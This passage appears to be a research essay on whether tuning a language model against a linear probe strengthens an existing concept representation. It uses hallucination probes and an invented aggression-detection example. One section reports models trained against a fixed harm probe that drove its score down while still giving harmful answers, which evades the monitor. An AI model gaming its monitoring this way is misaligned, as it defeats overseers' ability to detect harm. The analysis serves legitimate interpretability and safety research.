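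Ridder and colleagues compared their detector, built on Qwen3-4B, with one of Obeso and colleagues' tuned probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On Ridder and colleagues' test set, their detector had a token-level AUC of 0.93, against 0.70 for the probe. On questions without a supporting passage, the probe was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.69. If both methods had strengthened one general representation of falsehood, each detector should have worked well on both tests. The token-level comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because its loss requires only one token per fabricated item to score high, which lowers a token-level AUC. But the detector still led on Ridder and colleagues' test set, by 0.95 to 0.83, when each response got a single score. Each model seems to have learned something specific to its annotations.

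### Tuning towards a direction chosen in advance

Neither study of hallucinations held the original direction constant. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) came closer by choosing a direction for honesty before training Llama-2-13b-chat towards it. To find the direction, Ackerman gave the model true and false claims with instructions to be honest or dishonest and matching answers, then took the difference between the average activations. He shortlisted layers partly by how well the direction separated the examples, then chose among them by how much adding the direction changed the model's answers.

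The tuning targeted layers 11 to 17, at the line break before the word "Answer" in the prompt. Its main loss was

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

where h is the activation and v is the honesty direction. The loss is 0 when they point the same way and 0.5 when they point in opposite ways. A second loss, with a lower weight, kept the model's text from degenerating.

This differs from probe-tuning because the loss pushes every activation towards v, whether the claim is true or false. Suppose that true claims score 1 along v on average and false ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the loss adds 3 to every score, the averages become 4 and 2, but d′ is still 2. A model can match the honesty direction much more closely without becoming any better at separating truth from falsehood along it.

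The method changed what the model wrote. On 20 morally awkward questions, such as what to tell a child about Santa Claus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the tuned model more honest in 65% of cases and the original in 15%, and the rest were ties. On 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, the figures were 71% and 19%. GPT-4's ratings were similar. A model that Ackerman tuned only to choose the right answer to true-or-false questions showed no significant change on either set.

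That second model answered factual questions somewhat better than the original, but its activations matched the honesty direction less closely. Ackerman suggests that it was using a different mechanism to get the answers right. If so, tuning improved performance on the concept without strengthening the direction he had found for it. The evidence is only suggestive, because a lower average match doesn't show that true and false claims moved closer together. It also comes from tuning on outputs, where nothing forces the model to use that direction. But it shows why better performance alone is poor evidence of amplification.

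### One retrained layer

A different kind of comparison can show how much information is available in a model's activations before its lower layers change. In work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared linear probes with copies of a model whose last layers they had retrained (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). The task was to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts, half of which were harmful. The test prompts included 2,500 from people who had tried to get past earlier safeguards.

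The researchers scored each detector by a version of the AUC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Low false-alarm rates matter for a filter on ordinary traffic, where even 5% would be intolerable. For comparison, they trained smaller models as separate classifiers. The better linear probes performed between a classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute and one that used 9%. Retraining just the last layer did about as well as a classifier that used 25%.

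Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. More layers would probably have helped if the model had needed many steps to build a new representation for detecting these prompts. The activations that enter the last layer apparently already contain most of what is needed, in a form that a whole layer can use but a linear probe can't. When only the last layer is retrained, everything below it stays the same, so the retrained layer is in effect a large nonlinear probe on the original model. This suggests that the gain over the linear probe comes closer to consolidating an existing representation than to constructing a new one, provided the agreed limit on a probe's complexity allows for a whole layer.

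This is indirect evidence about probe-tuning, however, because Cunningham and colleagues trained the layers to write "harmful" or "not" after the prompt, not to improve a probe's score. A retrained layer can also use attention to gather evidence from the whole prompt, whereas the two probes that used the least compute combined tokens by a fixed rule. Their third probe didn't have this limit because it read the last token of an added question about whether the prompt was harmful. It did about as well as the better of those two, so the way of combining tokens probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

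### Why the gains fit several explanations

Obeso and colleagues may not have trained the best possible linear probes on the unchanged models. They report no comparison of layers, and other work suggests that their choice, 95% of the way through the model, may be too late. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is layer 30, only two before the end. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the median best layer was 7 to 11 layers before the end. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, searched for the best layer of the same Llama model and settled on layer 22.

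The choice of layer may not make a large difference to a probe's AUC. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) fitted probes to detect wrong answers to financial questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.778 at the best layer, layer 16, and 0.765 at layer 21. Across three models, the AUC stayed roughly level over the last third of the layers. If a better layer also added 0.013 in Obeso and colleagues' study, it would account for about a third of the gain on long answers. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ, and probes in *Confidently Wrong* lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUC even when applied to a different set of financial questions.

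A probe can also do better by reading from a different point within a layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, choosing the best layer but reading only from the usual point, the layer's output, recovered only 39% of the improvement available from searching all layers and components. Reading from the second normalization step, 60% of the way through the model, recovered 86% without any search. The paper covers general language tasks, but a search limited to layer outputs could easily miss a stronger pre-tuning probe for hallucinations too.

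A second explanation is that tuning adjusts so many numbers that the model could learn a good deal from the labels by itself. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,097 adjustable numbers. In Ridder and colleagues' set-up, the adapters in the lower half of the model have about 40 million, calculated from their rank of 32 and the size of the model's matrices.

Liang and Wang left the model unchanged and replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network, which has more capacity. They report that the AUC on long factual answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.902 to 0.953. If correct, that gain is nearly as large as the one from tuning the same model. The evidence is weak because their AUC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places for every probe and test set, which is very unlikely to be right. If the figures are accuracies, they are not very informative, because most tokens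 are not hallucinated. On medical answers, the linear probe did slightly better than the nonlinear one.

Capacity alone probably doesn't explain the results, though. Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence contained a hallucination. Asking the untuned models gave AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and this training improved on that only marginally. Adapters trained through the model's output therefore did worse than adapters trained through a probe, but the comparison isn't exact because the yes-or-no training used one label per sentence instead of one per token.

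The third explanation, consolidation, needs surprisingly little extra information. If two scores have independent errors and follow bell curves, the best combination of them has a d′ of

√(d′₁² + d′₂²)

To raise d′ from 1.49 to 1.76, the second score would need a d′ of about 0.9 by itself, or an AUC of about 0.75. Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 for the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B before tuning, which measures how improbable each token was under the model. The model computes that probability from the preceding token's activation, so it needn't be readable from the activation the probe reads. The adapters could use attention to carry it there.

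The adapters may have raised AUC by combining the probe's original signal with others the model already had, such as perplexity, which would be consolidation. Perplexity alone can't explain the whole rise in the 70B model, because a second score independent of the probe's would need an AUC of about 0.76, and perplexity reached only 0.71. Perplexity is also unlikely to be fully independent of the probe's score, so it would probably add less than an independent score with the same AUC. Entropy, information from other layers or signals from other tokens might make up the difference. However, AUC would rise in the same way if the adapters had amplified the original direction or built something new.

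### The comparisons that are missing

Some of these explanations would take little compute to test. A classifier could be trained on just Obeso and colleagues' probe and perplexity scores, leaving the model unchanged. If its AUC on new answers came close to 0.894, tuning would have added little to what those two scores already provide. A search over layers and components with the same loss and labels would show how much of the gain comes from reading the model at a better point.

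The games company could do both before tuning its chat model. It should then train a more powerful probe on the unchanged model. Anthropic's experiment suggests keeping the original layers fixed and training one additional layer that reads their activations and ends in a linear probe. The additional layer should have about as many trainable parameters as the adapters and be able to read several of the original layers, in case information fades before layer 14. If this probe matches the tuned model's AUC of 0.96, the information was already there and tuning mainly made it easier to read. If the tuned model still does clearly better, it becomes more likely that tuning created the information, though the additional layer may just have been harder to train.

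A control task can measure what the adapters can learn from labels alone. The company could tune a second copy of the model to detect messages that contain any of 200 randomly chosen ordinary words, then test it on new messages. Suppose tuning raises a linear probe's AUC on this meaningless category from 0.86 to 0.96, as large a gain as for aggression. The gain for aggression would then be no evidence that the model already had a concept of aggression to strengthen. A much smaller gain on the random words would make it more likely that tuning drew on something the model had learned in pretraining. The words need to be about as hard to detect as aggression before tuning, because a category that starts at 0.99 has little room to improve.

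It would also help to express the unchanged model's result as a share of what tuning achieves. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does this for a model's grasp of who did what to whom:

share = (score of unchanged model − score of random model) / (score of tuned model − score of random model)

If we measure performance by AUC and assume the random model scores 0.5, the share is 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B on long factual answers and 0.73 for Llama-2-7B in Ridder and colleagues' experiment. But a probe on a model with random weights may score considerably higher than 0.5. If it reached 0.70, the first share would fall to 0.79. The comparison also requires the "unchanged" model to be strictly unchanged. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, even the otherwise frozen model learns new token vectors, because the input format includes a separator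 that was never used that way in its earlier training.

Even a share of 0.90 leaves the source of the other tenth unknown. To identify it, the researchers would have to save the original direction and measure how the two classes separate along it after tuning.

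## How to tell after tuning whether the original direction was strengthened

Before tuning its chat model, the games company should save its probe and the constants it used to rescale the activations. After tuning, it can use them to measure how well the original direction separates aggressive from friendly messages in the tuned model. Several kinds of change could improve this separation, so the company also needs tests to identify the cause of any increase.

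### The tests in order

The simplest test is to apply the pre-tuning probe, unchanged, to the tuned model's activations. The company should calculate both the AUC and the separation d′, using the tuned model's class averages and within-class spread. If the AUC along the original direction rises from 0.86 to 0.96, that direction accounts for the whole improvement.

The company then fits a fresh probe to the tuned model. It should use messages that it kept out of tuning, because the adapters may have partly memorized their training messages and so separate those far better than new ones. The gap between the fresh probe's AUC and the pre-tuning probe's shows how much of the separation the original direction misses.

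The cosine between the two probes' directions measures how far the best direction has turned. Both directions need the same units, so Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, divides both models' activations by the untuned model's standard deviations. The baseline is the cosine the company already has between two pre-tuning probes fitted on separate halves of its messages. The company now refits the second probe on the same half in the tuned model and computes its cosine with the first. If the baseline is 0.80, a cosine of 0.78 is no evidence that tuning turned the direction.

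The pre-tuning probe can still work after tuning even if its cosine with the new best direction is low. If activations vary equally in every direction, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. An AUC of 0.96 would then fall only to 0.94 at a cosine of 0.87 (30 degrees), but to 0.67 at a cosine of 0.25. Real activations, however, vary much more in some directions than in others, and they contain a lot of duplication. If two coordinates are exact copies, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but give every message the same score.

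For this reason the company should also apply the fresh probe to the untuned model. If it does about as well there as the pre-tuning probe, it detects something that was readable before tuning. If the pre-tuning probe works on the tuned model but the fresh probe fails on the untuned one, tuning has probably kept the old cue and added another that the fresh probe relies on.

Tuning may also have shifted or rotated the activations of all texts, including those that have nothing to do with aggression. To correct for this, the company runs neutral text through both models and looks for the rotation R that minimizes

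Σᵢ ‖Rh′ᵢ − hᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the activations of token i in the untuned and tuned models, after subtracting each model's average. Matching the two sets of activations with a rotation is called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. A rotation preserves distances, so it can't enlarge the gap between the classes. Applying the pre-tuning probe to the rotated activations repeats the first test with the general change removed.

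Ridge regression allows any linear map, not only rotations. *PRISM* (2026) uses it to carry a direction from one model to a larger one, fitting the map on harmless prompts. The extra flexibility can improve the fit, but it also lets the map stretch or shrink the gap. With either method, the text used to fit the map must not include the labelled messages, or the map might undo the change the company wants to measure. Text in which nobody sounds even slightly annoyed isn't ideal either, because it gives little information about how to map the directions that matter.

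The last test is to tune again with the original direction removed throughout. If v is a direction of length 1, the model replaces each activation h by

h − (v·h)v

Removing only the probe's direction leaves some information about the concept. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the discriminant had an AUC of 0.93, and another probe could still reach 0.63 after its removal. Removing the difference of means as well makes the two class averages identical, so a linear probe has almost nothing left to use. The company should remove both directions at every layer up to 14, because the adapters could otherwise copy the concept from an earlier layer. It should calculate the directions one layer at a time from the bottom, since each removal changes the activations in the layers above, and then keep them fixed while training and testing the new adapters.

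A second run should remove random directions along which the activations vary about as much, in case removing any directions harms the model. Both runs should start from the same small random probe, because a fitted probe would have no initial signal in the run that removes the original directions. If the AUC ends up much lower without the original directions, tuning depended on information they carried. If it still reaches 0.96, tuning can work without them, although the original run may have used them.

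### What each kind of change predicts

The table shows the results to expect when only one kind of change occurs. The larger-probe row refers to the extra trainable layer on the unchanged model, described in the previous section. The repurposing predictions are for the direction that takes on a new role, such as the one for swearing at layer 6.

| Test | Amplification | Consolidation | Repurposing | Construction |
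|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tuning probe on the tuned model | d′ rises | d′ rises if the information goes into the original direction | d′ hardly changes | d′ rises only if the new distinction lies along the original direction |
| Fresh probe on the tuned model | Little better than the pre-tuning probe | Often better | Little better | Usually much better |
| Cosine of the two directions | Near the baseline | High or low | Near the baseline | Usually low |
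| Fresh probe on the untuned model | About as good as the pre-tuning probe | Often worse | About as good | Fails on the new distinction |
| First test after alignment | The rise remains | Any rise remains | Still little change | Any rise remains |
| Larger probe on the untuned model | Doesn't decide the matter | Matches the tuned model | Doesn't decide the matter | Falls short |
| Tuning with the direction removed | Most of the gain disappears | Part of the gain may survive | The gain that relied on it disappears | Most of the gain survives |

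Construction along the original direction is the hardest case to recognize. Suppose the untuned model doesn't count jibes, and the adapters learn to count them and add the count to the existing aggression score. The separation along the original direction rises, the fresh probe adds nothing, and the cosine stays near its baseline. This fits the strict definition of amplification, but the extra separation comes from a count the untuned model didn't have. This is especially likely with a fixed probe, because training pushes activations along that probe's direction. Only the larger probe, or a separate test on messages where the count decides the label, is likely to reveal it.

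A larger probe may fail because it had too little training data. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence that tuning constructed the concept than its success would be that tuning consolidated a concept the model already represented.

Probe tests can all miss repurposing, because the direction itself doesn't have to change. *Represented but misread* gives an example involving negated statements. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model it examined, but several untuned models answered poorly until further training corrected their answers. A before-and-after comparison of probes would have missed this improvement because the separation was already near its maximum.

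The paper located such changes by model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. For negated statements, the weights responsible were in the middle layers. The games company could join layers 1 to 6 of its untuned model to layers 7 to 14 of the tuned one. If the combined model shows most of the gain at layer 14, the upper layers are making better use of activations that tuning didn't change. That would fit either repurposing or consolidation. To show that the swearing direction in particular is involved, the company would have to change the activation along that direction in both the tuned and untuned models.

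### Similarity measures can disagree

General measures of similarity can't replace these tests. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations for the same texts before and after. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.96 in every case. Chopra then passed the activations through sparse autoencoders trained on the untuned model. After tuning on sentence pairs, the cosine similarity between the feature scores was 0.874 at layer 7 but only 0.557 at layer 22, where the raw activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.960.

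Both measurements can be right. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length. In the earlier example, with 768 coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1 and class averages 2.5 apart, a typical activation has a length of about 28. The change could therefore be about 7.8, three times the gap between the classes. So a change that barely affects the raw cosine could easily create or destroy the separation.

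The autoencoder's scores are more sensitive because each feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small change can switch it on or off. But the fall to 0.557 may exaggerate how much the model changed, because the autoencoder was trained only on the untuned model's activations and may describe the tuned model's activations poorly. Neither cosine uses annotations, so neither can show whether a particular concept became stronger.

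Tuning can also turn a direction fitted to annotations a long way without removing the concept. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the image model DINOv3 tuned to recognize individual gorillas. They fitted probes for the gorillas' sex, as labelled by primatologists, in the original and tuned models. The cosine between the two directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Yet the probes predicted sex about equally well in both models, with the AUC on new gorillas reaching 0.91 after tuning.

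Nolting and colleagues also applied each model's probes to the other model. Transfer stayed strong through most layers and weakened near the output. In the middle layers, age probes transferred better one way than the other. The low cosines therefore make the change look larger than it was in most of the network, but the weaker transfer near the output suggests that tuning did reorganize the concept there. Some of the change in the probes' direction may also be an accident of fitting, because the training images showed only 46 gorillas of known sex, and with so few individuals many different directions can separate the images perfectly.

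Tsatsos found a similar pattern in language models. He fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model tuned on another model's reasoning. The texts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed so that safe requests contain alarming words too. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a fresh probe achieved, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the angle alone.

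Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the reasoning models these turned by similar amounts, so most of the rotation seems to have been a general effect of the training. The games company could build control directions for message length or type of match. If those turn as much as the direction for aggression, the rotation is weak evidence of a change specific to aggression.

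### When the scores change but the separation doesn't

Applying an old probe to a new model can also create a false appearance of improvement. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts on 18 combinations of model update and dataset. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then kept both fixed when the model changed.

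The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, with no AUC changing by more than 0.0058, but the threshold often failed. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version.

| Mistral-7B | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged | 1.01% | 15.12% |
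| Harmful prompts flagged | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.911 |

The old probe caught twice as many harmful prompts after the update, but this is weak evidence of amplification because benign prompts also scored higher and the probe separated the two classes slightly less well than before. For the games company, a higher average score for aggressive messages, or a higher share of them above a fixed threshold, would be equally weak evidence. AUC and d′ are better measures because they don't change when every score rises by the same amount.

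Shire and Kim explain most of the failures by two numbers, the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the benign scores. They adjusted each old score s to

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. This reproduced the change in the share of benign prompts flagged to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, for which they had registered the predictions in advance. Adjusting only the average did so in 73%. In the nine cases where they report the remedy in detail, setting a new threshold on stored benign prompts brought the rate back to about 1%.

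General similarity was a poor guide here too. A standard measure of similarity between the activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 0.99 at every layer, where 1 is a perfect match, but the share of benign prompts flagged roughly tripled. In a separate experiment with safety training, the benign activations moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but they moved so far that the probe flagged 27 percentage points more of the harmful prompts.

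Aligning the new activations with the old ones preserved the ranking in every case. But with a ridge map, the share of benign prompts flagged was always more than a factor of 1.5 from its target. Rotations did better but still missed in 13 of 27 cases. The games company can use alignment to compare separations, but it should choose a new threshold before using the probe in its chat.

### Training a model on its probe's scores

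Researchers can make a probe's score the goal of training, in which case the score may improve with little change in what the model does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers that people had labelled. The models then wrote new answers, and LoRA adapters learned to lower the probe's score for them. For one probe, the loss on each token was

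max(0, 1 + z)

where a positive score z indicates harm. The loss is zero once every token scores −1 or less. An additional penalty limited changes to the model's ordinary answers.

With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to judge how useful an answer would be for a harmful purpose, remained above 0.40 out of 1. The adapters had shifted harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, past the probe's boundary, without bringing the two classes together. A new linear probe fitted after training had an AUC of 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

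In other runs, the researchers refitted the probe on the same labelled answers after every adapter update, and the models became much less harmful. With similar training on honesty, Qwen3-14B's share of honest answers under pressure to lie rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, and to 75% with several. Refitting probably helps because the boundary moves with the activations. Shifting both classes then lowers the loss only briefly, so the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples.

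The refitted probes' directions turned by up to about 90 degrees, yet fresh linear probes could still detect harmful answers with an AUC of 0.87 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama. The concept remained readable even though the original direction was no longer the best one. However, the fresh probes may not have detected the same concept. When a model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may have been responding to the topic as much as the harm. The improvement in behaviour was also flawed, because many of the less harmful answers, especially Mistral's, were disrupted text.

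One experiment comes fairly close to the test of removing the original direction. After training with refitted probes, the researchers removed the directions that usually control refusal. The harmfulness score changed by only −0.03 to +0.07, whereas the same procedure raised the ordinary Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The new behaviour evidently didn't depend on the usual refusal directions. But the experiment can't show whether the training needed the original direction for harm, because refusing a request is different from recognizing harm and the directions were removed only after training.

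Probe-tuning has a safeguard that this method lacks. Its loss rewards high scores for aggressive messages and low scores for friendly ones, so shifting every message in the same direction doesn't satisfy it. But the training still directly raises a fixed probe's score, so a rise mainly shows that the training worked. For evidence that its model already had the concept, the company needs results that the training didn't directly reward, such as those from the larger probe on the untuned model or the run with the original directions removed.

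### Slow drift

The length of training can also affect the results. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small models an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then trained the models further on text that used only some of these expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the other expansions, but continued to represent them as synonyms, often for more than ten times as many steps, and could still use them to predict what came next. Luo and colleagues saw the same order in a model that had learned two languages and then continued training on only one.

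They attribute the later change to accumulated noise in the weight updates. Behaviour changed after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the representations drifted after a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second, leaving a longer period in which the model has learned the task but its representations are mostly intact.

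If probe-tuning behaves similarly, a direction that turns late in a long run may only have drifted. The company might mistake the resulting lower cosine and weaker pre-tuning probe for signs that tuning constructed a new direction. It can guard against this by measuring the direction repeatedly during tuning and trying a lower learning rate. The timing may differ in probe-tuning, however, because Luo and colleagues trained their models on text and gave them no new distinction to learn.

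### A worked protocol for aggression

The numbers in this example are invented. The games company has 5,000 messages, half of which its moderators labelled aggressive. It uses 2,000 for tuning, 1,500 for fitting probes, 500 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test, and puts all messages from a conversation in the same group. It fits a probe at layer 14 before tuning and saves it. Two probes fitted on separate halves of the probe-fitting messages have a cosine similarity of 0.80, which is the baseline.

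The company then tunes the adapters and the probe together, so that training can find another direction if that works better. Every 100 steps, it saves the adapters and measures the AUC of the pre-tuning probe and of a fresh one. It stops at step 300, when the fresh probe's AUC levels off on the messages used for choosing settings. By then, the cosine has fallen from 0.80 to 0.66. In a run that continues to step 3,000, the cosine falls to 0.45 but the AUC doesn't improve, so the later change in direction looks like drift.

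The company now makes its final measurements. The d′ values follow from the AUCs, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tuning probe, untuned model | 0.86 | 1.53 |
| Pre-tuning probe, tuned model | 0.92 | 1.99 |
| Pre-tuning probe, tuned model after alignment | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| Fresh probe, tuned model | 0.96 | 2.48 |
| Fresh probe, untuned model | 0.82 | 1.29 |
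| Larger probe, untuned model | 0.94 | 2.20 |
| Fresh probe after tuning without the original directions | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Fresh probe after tuning without random directions | 0.95 | 2.33 |

The original direction became stronger. Its d′ rose by 0.46, about half of the total rise of 0.95. With 500 test messages per class, the AUC of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.90 to 0.94, so the further gain from alignment is too small to interpret. The fresh probe also works fairly well on the untuned model, which suggests that most of what it detects was already in that model.

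The larger probe achieves about 70% of the rise in d′ without any tuning, so most of the gain seems to come from consolidating information the model already represented, partly into the original direction. The other 30% might be new, or the larger probe might have needed more data to find it. Tuning with the original directions removed gives an AUC 0.05 lower than tuning with random directions removed. The original directions therefore helped, but the adapters could achieve most of the separation without them.

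To investigate the remainder, the company looks at 200 test messages whose labels depend only on the number of earlier jibes. On these messages, the larger probe on the untuned model has an AUC of 0.52 and the fresh probe on the tuned model has 0.90, so the adapters probably created a representation of the count. The pre-tuning probe's AUC on the same messages rises from 0.51 to 0.78 after tuning, so some of this new information lies along the original direction. Part of the apparent strengthening of the old concept therefore comes from a distinction that the larger probe did not detect in the untuned model.

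The company should repeat the tuning with several random starting points and resample whole conversations when it calculates uncertainty. If the original direction accounts for half the gain in one run and almost none in the next, its role depends on chance during training, and the company shouldn't generalize from the first run.
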